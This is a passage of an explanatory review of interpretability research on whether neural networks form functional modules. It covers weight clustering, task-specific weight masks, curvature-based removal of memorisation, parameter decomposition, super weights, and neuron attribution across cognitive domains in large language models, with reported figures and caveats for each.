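To test whether clusters are a by-product of gradient descent or form only when a network learns something, Filan and colleagues trained dense networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 such images, the networks couldn't do better than guessing. Before pruning, their n-cuts stayed in the range of untrained networks, even after 1,000 passes through the data. After pruning, their n-cuts matched those of their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten had lower n-cuts than every one of their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was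 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 of networks trained on real digits.

This is good evidence that the clusters come with learning and not from weight updates alone. It also suggests that they don't need data with separable parts, since random images have none. Both the choice of which weights survive pruning and the values of those weights contribute to the clustering. When the researchers shuffled only the surviving weights and left the pruned ones in place, the copies were more clustered than fully shuffled ones but less clustered than the trained networks.

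The structure of the task can still strengthen clustering. Filan and colleagues squeezed two images side by side into one, so that a network could process each half separately. In the "same" version, both halves showed the same class, and that class was the correct answer. In the "diff" version, the classes were independent, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. Dense networks trained on the "diff" version beat their shuffled copies by more:

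| Images | Version | n-cut after pruning | n-cut of shuffled copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Same | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 |
| Digits | Diff | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 |
| Clothing | Same | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 |
| Clothing | Diff | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 |

Clustering did not consistently increase in absolute terms, because the n-cut fell for digits but rose for clothing. The "diff" version was also harder, with test accuracy falling from about 99% to 92–94% for digits and from about 94% to 72% for clothing, so the larger differences could reflect difficulty as well as parallel processing. The n-cut also does not measure whether the clusters correspond to the left and right images. For convolutional networks, the researchers put the two images in separate input channels. Clustering increased somewhat both in absolute terms and relative to the networks' copies, but the networks were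 still rarely more clustered than all their copies.

Two further tasks gave conflicting hints. In one, dense networks trained to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms, such as x² and x²y², were clearly more clustered than their copies. This held in most cases even with an L1 or L2 penalty, so the effect of weight penalties depends on the task. In the other, Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines. If separate parts of the network handled each kind of image, the mixture should have produced more clustering than either dataset alone, but its n-cut was between the values for the two datasets.

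The initial weights also strongly influenced clustering. The researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. They trained and pruned the dense networks as usual. On MNIST, the average n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75 without loss of accuracy. Equally accurate networks trained on the same data can therefore differ widely in how clustered they are. The same method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

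### Whether the clusters have functions

Hod and colleagues used ablation and feature visualisation to test the functions of clusters. They divided networks into 16 or 32 clusters and split each cluster by layer, because different layers tend to represent different things. They then compared the importance and coherence of each piece with those of its 19 random groups. A piece is important if ablating it greatly lowers accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features. To measure coherence, they checked whether ablation lowered accuracy much more on some classes than on others, and whether a single synthetic image could strongly activate the whole piece.

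The main statistic is the average of −ln p over all pieces, where p is a piece's rank among its random groups, expressed as a percentile with low values for high importance. This gives most weight to pieces that outrank nearly all their groups. If clustering made no difference, the average would be about 0.98. However, the statistic can be high even when a typical piece is no more important than a random group. If half the pieces ranked first among their 20 groups and half ranked last, the percentiles would be 0.025 and 0.975, and the average would be about 1.86.

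Something like this happened in several networks. For clusters based on the weights of the whole network, the results for importance were:

| Network | Statistic (0.98 expected by chance) | Average importance (1 = same as random groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

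Clustering found some unusually important groups in all five networks, but in three of them the average cluster mattered less than a random group. These results support using clusters to find parts worth studying, but not treating every cluster as a module.

The results for coherence depended on the measure. A single image could usually drive the neurons of a piece together more strongly than those of a random group, but ablating a piece generally produced smaller differences between classes than ablating a random group. So the clusters don't correspond to classes such as "dog" or "lorry", though they may serve features that many classes share. The image result may not be evidence of this, because neurons in the same layer have no edges between them and are grouped by their strong edges to the same neurons in neighbouring layers. Neurons with shared inputs are easy to drive with one image,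 whether or not they carry out a distinct subtask.

Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by how closely their activations were correlated, and found no clear advantage over using the weights. One might conclude that the choice of method hardly matters. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, reached a different conclusion by separating what drives a neuron from what the neuron affects. They trained 270 small dense networks on MNIST and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For every pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated two kinds of similarity:

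- **Upstream similarity** is high when two neurons respond to inputs in similar ways. The researchers measured it from the neurons' activations across images and from their sensitivity to small changes in the pixels.
- **Downstream similarity** is high when two neurons have similar or interacting effects. The researchers measured it from how small changes in the neurons alter the network's outputs and its loss.

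They then grouped the neurons to maximise Q, the score that Béna and Goodman used for connections between two halves of a network. The groups are based on activations and gradients, so neurons in the same group need not be strongly connected. Different upstream measures produced similar groups, and so did different downstream measures, but upstream and downstream groups had little in common. Two neurons can respond to the same strokes of a digit but push the network towards different answers, so "neurons with the same function" is ambiguous. The graph of Filan and colleagues doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it treats incoming and outgoing weights alike.

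Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to spread functions out and lower Q, but it raised Q more than any weight penalty did, while the number of groups hardly changed. The neurons within each group had become near-copies, presumably so that one could stand in when another was switched off. The researchers suggest that this may also be why dropout increased clustering in the weights. If so, part of that increase reflects duplication rather than a division of labour. Duplication could also make a cluster look important in an ablation test, because ablating all the copies removes a function that would survive the loss of a random group of neurons.

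### Pretrained models and forced clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, describe the clusters of ordinary networks as highly enmeshed. Their aim was to split a network into parts that people could study separately, so they asked how much connection strength stays inside the clusters. They took one layer of weights at a time, sorted its input neurons and its output neurons into k clusters each, and calculated

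C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With k clusters of equal size and no structure, C would be about 1/k, the chance level. For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, C was 0.6 with two clusters, against a chance level of 0.5. For the language model Pythia-70m, C was 0.601 with two clusters, but slightly below chance with four (0.240 against 0.25) and eight (0.120 against 0.125).

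The values at or below chance may be partly due to the procedure. The published algorithm clusters the inputs and outputs separately and has no step to pair each input cluster with the output cluster it connects to most strongly. In the first network of the worked example, the correct pairing gives C = 1.62/1.64 ≈ 0.99, while the reverse pairing gives 0.01. If the code used for the experiments also omits this step, a strongly clustered layer could score close to chance.

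Golechha and colleagues then added a reward for higher C to the training objective. They arbitrarily assigned neurons to equal-sized clusters and let training remove the connections between clusters. With four clusters, two passes of further training raised C in Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned addition with remainders perfectly while its clusters became completely separate.

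Separating the clusters did not make them more specialised. The researchers tested this by switching off one cluster at a time, or all but one. In the CIFAR-10 network, some clusters were necessary and nearly sufficient for particular labels, such as "truck", but groups in an ordinary network showed similar preferences. In Gemma, a language model they trained further on chemistry questions, clusters did not specialise by question type with or without the reward. The GPT-2 results are inconclusive because the main text and an appendix give opposite interpretations of the same figure.

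The reward did make the computations more compact. The researchers removed connections one by one to find the smallest part of the CIFAR-10 network that could still recognise each label. These parts had on average 61% more weights in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. Deleting the connections between clusters can't account for this difference, because those connections made up less than 0.4% of all weights. Forced clustering may therefore make a network easier to analyse without giving each cluster a function of its own. The separated halves of Béna and Goodman's networks also often failed to specialise.

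### How far the studies disagree

"More clustered than chance" and "highly enmeshed" sound like opposite findings, but they answer different questions.

| | Filan and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Connection strength | Absolute weight | Squared weight |
| Part of the network | All layers together | One layer at a time |
| Comparison | Shuffled copies of the same network | 1/k |
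| Main question | Is the arrangement of weights unlikely to arise by chance? | Are the clusters separate enough to study alone? |

Squaring the weights probably doesn't explain the lower figures. When the strong weights lie inside clusters, squaring makes the clusters look more separate. In the worked example, it raises the share of strength inside clusters from 0.90 to 0.99.

Whether a study covers one layer or all of them affects the score more than the formula does. With four clusters, the pruned dense networks trained on MNIST without dropout had an average n-cut of 2.00, so half of an average cluster's connection strength stayed inside it. Shuffled copies of these networks kept 49% inside, which is also far above the 24% in Pythia-70m. A cluster that spans several layers can contain many of the connections between them, however they are arranged, and a measure that covers one layer excludes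 this advantage. The formulas are closely related, since for a fixed number of clusters, minimising the n-cut is equivalent to maximising a version of Q that divides each cluster's contribution by its total degree, a known result that *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) summarises.

The two studies also used different networks. Filan and colleagues got their clearest results with pruned dense networks and simple images. On CIFAR-10 without pruning, only one of their 25 VGG networks was more clustered than all its shuffled copies, which fits the weak clustering that Golechha and colleagues found on the same dataset. Filan and colleagues tested no language models, and Golechha and colleagues used no shuffled copies, so the C of Pythia-70m doesn't show whether its weights are more clustered than the same weights in random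 order.

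## Finding the individual weights that carry one function

Clustering assigns whole neurons to groups, which can hide the different functions of a neuron's individual weights. Suppose a hidden neuron receives inputs A and B, and one task uses only A while another uses only B. Disabling the neuron harms both tasks, but removing the weight from A harms only the first. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) therefore compares neurons to wires that carry signals for many purposes, and looks for functions in the weights. Functions also have far more room to separate among weights than among neurons, since two adjacent dense layers of 2,000 neurons each have four million weights between them.

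### Training a mask

To find the weights that serve one task, Csordás and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight an on/off switch. The switch for weight i has a learned number lᵢ and is on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)), which starts at 0.9.
3. Train only the switches, using examples of one task. At each step, the algorithm sets the switches at random according to their probabilities, measures the error and adjusts the numbers lᵢ to reduce the task loss plus a penalty, α(l₁ + l₂ + … + l_N). The penalty favours switching weights off, so a switch tends to stay on only if the task needs its weight.
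4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5. These make up the mask for the task.
5. Invert the mask, which removes exactly these weights and keeps all the others, and test the network on every task.

If the weights in the mask serve only one task, the inverted network should fail at that task but still perform the others. If two tasks share essential weights, it should fail at both, so the result is clear only when the two sets of weights do not overlap. Each switch is either on or off because intermediate settings would rescale the weights and could change what the network computes.

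If the penalty strength, α, is too low, it leaves unneeded weights in the mask, and the tasks seem to share more weights than they do. The mask loses weights that the task needs if α is too high. The researchers calibrated α on the full set of tasks, raising it until accuracy began to fall and then lowering it slightly.

### Different operations and repeated ones

In one experiment, networks had to add or multiply two numbers below 100 and give the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which to perform. In another, called double addition, the networks had to compute a + b and c + d, and each pair had its own inputs and outputs. A network could in principle learn addition once and use it for both pairs. To make this possible in a dense network, the researchers presented one pair at a time. They also tested LSTMs, a common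 type of recurrent network. The average accuracies over ten runs were as follows, with guessing at about 1%:

| Network and mask | Only the mask's weights: own task | Only the mask's weights: other task | Without the mask's weights: own task | Without the mask's weights: other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, addition | 100% | 0% | 13% | 69% |
| Dense, multiplication | 100% | 1% | 17% | 20% |
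| LSTM, addition | 100% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM, multiplication | 100% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Dense, first pair | 100% | 1% | 20% | 94% |
| Dense, second pair | 100% | 1% | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM, first pair | 100% | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, second pair | 100% | 1% | 2% | 99% |

Addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which may help explain why removing the multiplication weights impaired addition so much in the dense network. In the LSTM, removing either operation's weights also broke the other. The networks therefore separated the two operations only partly. With only its addition weights, the dense network tended to add even when instructed to multiply. The LSTM tended to give an answer that was neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were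 more intertwined.

In double addition, the networks learned the same operation twice, in largely separate weights. Removing one pair's weights also cuts its private inputs and outputs, so failure on that pair is expected. The network's continued ability to add the other pair is more informative. The researchers also inverted the masks in the hidden layers only, keeping all the input and output connections that the full task needed. The dense network's accuracy was then 7–8% on the pair whose hidden weights were missing and 62–63% on the other. The LSTM's was 16% and 97–99%, respectively.

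The method can detect reuse when it exists. When the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers could not distinguish the two, the masks shared almost all their hidden weights. But the masks don't find every set of weights that can do a task. When the researchers removed the weights in one pair's mask from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers intact, the network still had about 90% accuracy on both pairs. Other weights could evidently compute the same sum. A mask therefore identifies weights that are together sufficient for a task, but the network may not need them.

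Double addition produced less sharing than addition and multiplication, although it should have produced more if similar operations grouped together during training. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depended more on the location of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the operations. They suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network would have to move c and d to where it adds a and b, in the same format, and the weights that move data also transform it. This counts against the strong version of the grouping claim, in which all the weights that serve one function lie together.

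Spare capacity also made reuse less likely. The researchers trained one network on a series of tasks that used the same handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order for each task. The network learned a new first layer for every task, so it could have reused all the later layers. Yet the tasks shared fewer than 20% of the weights until a layer ran out of free ones. The small output layer was the first to fill up and begin sharing. Networks that were too small to learn their tasks well also tended to share more weights.

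A network can use different weights even for commands that follow the same rules. In a test called SCAN, networks translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a selection that included "jump" alone but no combinations containing it. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, although the selection still paired "twice" and similar words with other verbs. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the output-layer weights for the "jump" move. Some of the network's weights had evidently served particular combinations instead of general rules.

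### Weights for single image classes

Hod and colleagues found that clusters of neurons in image classifiers did not correspond to classes such as "dog". Individual weights can still be specific to a class. Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten more masks that each left out a different class. They kept the output layer the same, so the network could still predict any class. In a small convolutional network, accuracy fell by 40–60% on the omitted class but only slightly on the others. A much deeper network, ResNet-110, also depended on weights specific to single classes.

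Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. This suggests that it could still detect features the classes share. Removing the weights had a roughly 30–40% larger effect with dropout than without it, which fits the stronger clustering that Filan and colleagues found with dropout. However, because "aeroplane" is always a wrong answer when the training examples contain no aeroplanes, the mask may also remove weights that other classes use a little but that push the network towards this answer.

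Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, looked for all the weights that a class needs, not only those that no other class uses. They did this for each of AlexNet's 1,000 categories:

1. Estimate each weight's contribution to the category's output by multiplying activations by gradients, and average the result over images. Four images per category were enough for a stable ranking.
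2. Set the weights with the lowest scores to zero, first in the dense layers and then in the convolutional ones, until accuracy on the category falls below a threshold. Adjust the bias of the category's output to make up for any overall shift in its activation.
3. Test the remaining circuit on 30 new images from each category.

The circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for the intact network, and 45.3% sparsity. Sparsity normally means the share of weights removed, so a typical circuit would still contain more than half the network. Some pairs of categories had clearly different circuits, but most overlapped heavily. If two circuits each kept a random 54.7% of the weights, they would by chance share about 38% of the weights that either uses, so only overlap clearly above or below this level indicates sharing or separation. Together, the two studies suggest that image classes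 rely mostly on common weights, with a smaller number that matter for one class in particular.

### Whether a mask finds a module or creates one

A network with a million weights has 2^1,000,000 possible masks. Since a search over masks can find working sub-networks even among random weights, it could also assemble one that the trained network never used. Csordás and colleagues ran several checks for this problem.

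They first tested whether the search gives consistent results. They trained two masks for each of 100 combinations of a trained network and a pair of image classes. On average, 93% of the weights that appeared in either mask appeared in both. This rules out an arbitrary choice among many equally good masks, but the search could still construct the same artificial solution each time.

The researchers checked this more directly by applying a mask to only the early or only the late layers and leaving the rest of the network intact. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked half should produce signals that the intact half cannot use. In nearly all the networks they tested, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was the large dense network on double addition when they masked its early layers. A smaller version behaved like the others, and the researchers suspect that the large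 one combined several parallel routes to the answer. The LSTM results are therefore firmer evidence for two separate adders than the dense-network results.

Whether a mask isolates an existing function or creates a new one also depends on its training goal. Csordás and colleagues trained masks to do part of what the network had already learned, which put little pressure on them to create something else. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues tested masks trained to make a language model fail on passages it had memorised, in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). When the masked model met such a passage, it often repeated the word "measure". The original model is unlikely to have had a part for doing this, so the mask probably created the behaviour.

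### Separating memorisation by loss curvature

Merullo and colleagues also developed a method that does not search for weights that suit a chosen task. It ranks patterns of weights by curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage can depend strongly on a direction that hardly any other text uses. Suppose that changing the weights in one direction gives a curvature of 100 for one text and zero for 999 others, while another direction gives a curvature of 1 for all of them. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the direction that serves a single text looks flat overall. The method uses this difference:

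1. Run about 20 million tokens (words or word fragments) of training text through the model. For each weight matrix W, record the activations a that enter it and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. Average the products aaᵀ to obtain a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to obtain a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ. Each combination gives a pattern of weights, uᵢvⱼᵀ, with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
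4. Write W as a weighted sum of these patterns and delete those with the lowest curvature.

Each pattern can involve every weight in the matrix, so the method separates mixtures of weights rather than individual weights. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, the researchers edited three late layers and kept the patterns that accounted for 60% of the total curvature. They compared the result with the learned mask and with singular value decomposition, which ranks patterns by their strength in W without using the data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

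| Version of the model | Memorised training passages recited exactly | Memorised quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Learned mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The learned mask, which the researchers had trained on other memorised passages, worked much less well on famous quotations. It seems to have captured something about the kind of text it was trained on rather than a general mechanism for recitation. The curvature method needed no memorised examples to rank the patterns, although the researchers used some to choose which layers to edit. Its advantage over singular values was small in this model but clearer in the 1B version, where 27.7% of quotations survived the curvature method and 39.6% survived the singular-value method.

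The edit affected other abilities to different degrees. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on questions that required facts from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

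General damage to the model does not fully explain this. The learned mask raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, yet it reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 67.5% to 61.0%, while the curvature edit reduced it to 44.7%. But the results form a gradual scale, with no sharp line between a memory module and a reasoning module. They also show only half of a double dissociation, which would require a second edit that harms reasoning but spares recitation. Merullo and colleagues add that low-curvature patterns could contain mechanisms for precise calculation as well as memorised answers.

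The method also worked on image classifiers trained to memorise random labels for 10% of their training images. After the edit, the classifiers gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The separation between memorised images and others depended strongly on weight decay, which continually shrinks weights during training. It tended to grow with stronger decay and jumped at a setting of about 0.3. At least in these networks, then, weight decay affected how separately the network stored memorised and general information.

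### Splitting the weights into components

A curvature edit splits a ranked list at one point. Parameter decomposition instead aims to split all of a network's weights into components, only a few of which are needed for any given input. The components add up to the original weights, so a weight of 0.8 might consist of 0.5 from one component and 0.3 from another. Two functions can therefore share a weight as well as a neuron.

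*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) trains such components with three losses. The first makes the components add up to the original weights. For the second, the method again uses gradients to estimate which components contribute most to the output for a given input, and trains those components to reproduce that output on their own. The third penalises components that involve more layers or more independent directions than necessary.

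They tested the method on a small network that computed 100 functions with only 50 neurons in its hidden layer, so the functions had to share neurons. Each function was xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), applied to a different input. The method recovered a component for each of the 100 functions. When the researchers ablated half of all the components but spared the one for the active input, the output usually changed little. When the ablated half included that component, the error rose sharply. Some components also carried part of a second function, so the separation was imperfect. Still, the experiment clearly shows that functions can be separable in the weights even when they are inseparable by neuron. The researchers also knew the right answer in advance, which is an advantage over most studies of real models.

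The original method needed too much compute for large models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the successor to this method uses simpler pieces and learns how important each one is for a given input. Each piece has the form uvᵀ, which *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) interprets as reading one direction, v, from a layer's input and writing another, u, to its output.

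In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a further version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. For every token, an auxiliary network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, in whole or in part, without changing the output. Training checks this with random combinations of removals and with combinations that an algorithm selects to do as much damage as possible.

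This requirement guards against invented modules better than an ordinary mask does. A mask only has to work when all the other weights are off, but here the important pieces must also work when any of the supposedly unimportant ones are turned back on. For instance, if two pieces cancel each other out, removing both has no effect but removing one does, so the method should count both as important.

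The main results were:

- **Number of pieces:** the researchers allowed for 38,912 pieces, but the decomposition used only about 10,000. An average token needed 205 of them, or about 2%.
- **Effect of the allowance:** in four runs with between half and four times the standard allowance, the number in use stayed at about 6,500–7,000 by a stricter count. It therefore seems to reflect the model more than the settings of the method.
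- **Accuracy:** the original model had a loss of 2.71. With only the important pieces for each token, the loss was 2.94, which the original had already reached after about 12% of its training.
- **Robustness:** with 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the outputs differed from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence). With 160 steps, the difference was 25.3.

The last two results limit what one can conclude. The pieces that the method labels unimportant still together contribute a good deal, and a longer search can find combinations whose removal ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the decomposition remains approximate.

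One of their examples shows that a function can be concentrated in a few patterns of weights but spread over several attention heads, which are the parallel parts of the layers that move information between tokens. Researchers often treat each head as having its own function, and this can be misleading. In the second layer of this model, one pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Ablating one of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while ablating most of the other comparable pieces changed it very little.

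### Weights that everything depends on

Removing just one of some individual weights cripples a language model. Yu and colleagues named these super weights and located them through unusual spikes in activations. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but notes that the original evaluation covered a narrow range of architectures. A large value is not enough to identify a super weight, since removing the weights with the largest values had no effect in two models.

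Super weights show that a few weights can matter far more than the rest, but they are not evidence that networks group weights by function. If removing a weight ruins every ability, the damage does not show which particular function the weight serves, if any. Evidence of grouping has to come from selective damage, as when the LSTM could no longer do one addition but could still do the other. Researchers who ablate weights chosen for one task therefore also need to test unrelated tasks, because a single super weight among those removed could cause a large drop in performance that isn't specific to the chosen task.

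## Disabling neurons in large language models

Selective damage is harder to test for in a large language model, because a single model does arithmetic, follows grammar and answers questions about people's feelings, and has far too many neurons to disable one at a time. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks and six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (weights and biases). They sorted the tasks into four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different network of human brain regions, and asked whether tasks from the same domain rely on the same neurons.

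| Domain | Tasks | Example | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses" → "stand" | "The actress" → "stands" |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = 3 | 130 − 129 = 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | Is a bottle or a brick easier to stack? Brick | Which is harder to stack? Bottle |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition and feels joyful | Ali lost and feels sad |

Each layer of these models has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The neurons in this study are the hidden units of the feed-forward parts, and each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of these units.

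### Scoring neurons with minimal pairs

The two versions of a problem in the table form a minimal pair. They differ as little as possible but have different correct answers, so a neuron that matters for the answer should behave differently in each. To find such neurons directly, researchers could give one neuron the activation it has in the changed version, run the model again and see how far its answer shifts. Doing this for every neuron would take millions of runs. Han and colleagues used attribution patching, a fast estimate of the same effect:

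score = (activation on the original − activation on the changed version) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer rises as the neuron's activation rises. The model expresses this preference as the difference between the raw scores, or logits, of the two answers. Suppose the original text is "The keys on the table", which requires "are", and the changed version begins "The key", which requires "is". Four invented neurons show how the formula works:

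| Neuron | Activation, original | Activation, changed | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| C | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.40 |

Neuron A responds to the plural and pushes the model towards "are". Neuron B responds even more strongly but hardly affects the verb. Neuron C is very active and has a large effect on the answer, but scores zero because its activation is the same in both versions. Neuron D pushes the model away from the correct answer. Neuron A's score of 0.60 predicts that replacing its activation with the one from the changed version would reduce the lead of "are" over "is" by 0.60. This would be exact if the gradient stayed constant as the activation changed, but in a real network the gradient usually changes too.

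The researchers calculated the scores at the last token before the answer and added them over all the pairs in a task. For each task, they kept the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1% of the model's neurons, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523.

### Overlap and damage

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one list. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

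The researchers then tested whether the neurons have the predicted effects. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a problem from a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on the changed version of that problem. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy was the share of minimal pairs for which the model preferred the correct answer in both versions, so guessing independently on each version would give 25%. They included a task for a model only if the intact model reached at least 60%.

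Average accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The first figure gives every pair of tasks equal weight, and 380 of the 580 pairs within domains are pairs of formal reasoning tasks, where the damage was greatest. If each domain counts equally, the average loss is about 19 points. The domains differed considerably:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss on the domain's tasks from swapping other domains' neurons |
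|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language comes closest to a clean double dissociation. Swapping language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and swapping reasoning neurons hardly affected language. The evidence for a separate social domain is much weaker. Swapping social neurons harmed social tasks only about twice as much as swapping the neurons of other domains. Neither comparison of accuracy losses was statistically significant for the social domain, although its overlap was.

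Results were similar across the six models. Overlap within domains was 3.5 to 5.9 times the overlap across domains, and same-domain accuracy losses ranged from 18 to 26 points. The rank correlation between models (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.70 for overlap, so if one model has more overlap between tasks A and B than between tasks C and D, another model has the same order about 85% of the time. There was no clear trend with model size. The 24-billion and 70-billion-parameter models both had the lowest ratio, 3.5, and one of the 32-billion-parameter models had the highest, 5.9.

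### The same layers, different neurons

The top neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, but they were largely different neurons. The domains therefore differed more in which neurons they used than in depth, and a count of neurons per layer would have missed most of the separation.

Only language neurons also appeared in substantial numbers in the early layers. Han and colleagues suggest that early layers parse the text and later ones reason about it. However, the method may partly explain this difference, since it scores neurons only at the last token before the answer. In at least three of the eight language tasks, the word that differs between the two versions is the last word before the answer, as in "The actresses", so early neurons at that position can respond to the difference immediately. In "132 − 129 =", the last token is the same in both versions,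 and a neuron there can respond to the changed number only after attention has carried information about it to that position. Scoring neurons at every position would show whether reasoning tasks also depend on early layers.

### How separate the domains are

An overlap of 12.9% is low for tasks that supposedly share a module. Two equally long lists with this overlap have about 23% of their neurons in common, so more than three-quarters of a typical task's top neurons are missing from the list for another task in the same domain. Lists with a 3.0% overlap share about 6%. Two random lists would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance. The results therefore show a strong tendency towards separation, but not four self-contained sets of neurons.

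The size of this tendency depends on how many neurons the researchers include:

| Neurons included per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The overlaps are averages over all six models. The accuracy losses come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and match averages that weight the four domains equally. Overlap is higher within domains than across them at every threshold, so the choice of 0.1% did not create the pattern. But at 5% it is only 1.4 times as high. Longer lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists of 5% would overlap by less than 3%, well below 10.2%. A task's most important neurons are fairly specialised, much more so than its many weaker contributors.

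The accuracy losses also depend on how the researchers disabled the neurons. Giving a neuron its activation from the changed version does more than silence it, because it actively pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Two alternatives are to set the activation to zero or to its average over a collection of text. For Qwen2.5-32B, the losses on other tasks in the same domain were:

| Domain | Swapped activation | Average activation | Zero |
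|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With the two alternatives, the losses on tasks in other domains were only 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the damage was still selective. But the models could solve most problems without these neurons. The large headline losses show that the neurons carry information about which answer is correct and that the model uses it, but not that the neurons are indispensable. In this respect, the result resembles that of Csordás and colleagues, who used trained masks to identify weights that were sufficient but not always necessary.

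Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how being stored in a hot car affects a rubber band. When they set the model's language neurons to zero, it described the physics correctly but made grammatical errors. Setting its physical reasoning neurons to zero instead led it to write grammatical sentences with false conclusions. This is a single example, and it used the 5% threshold, at which the neurons are least selective.

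### Rival explanations for the overlap

Tasks in the same domain also have similar wording. The formal domain contains eight versions of arithmetic with two or three numbers, some written in digits and some in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template. So the models might simply use similar neurons for similar text.

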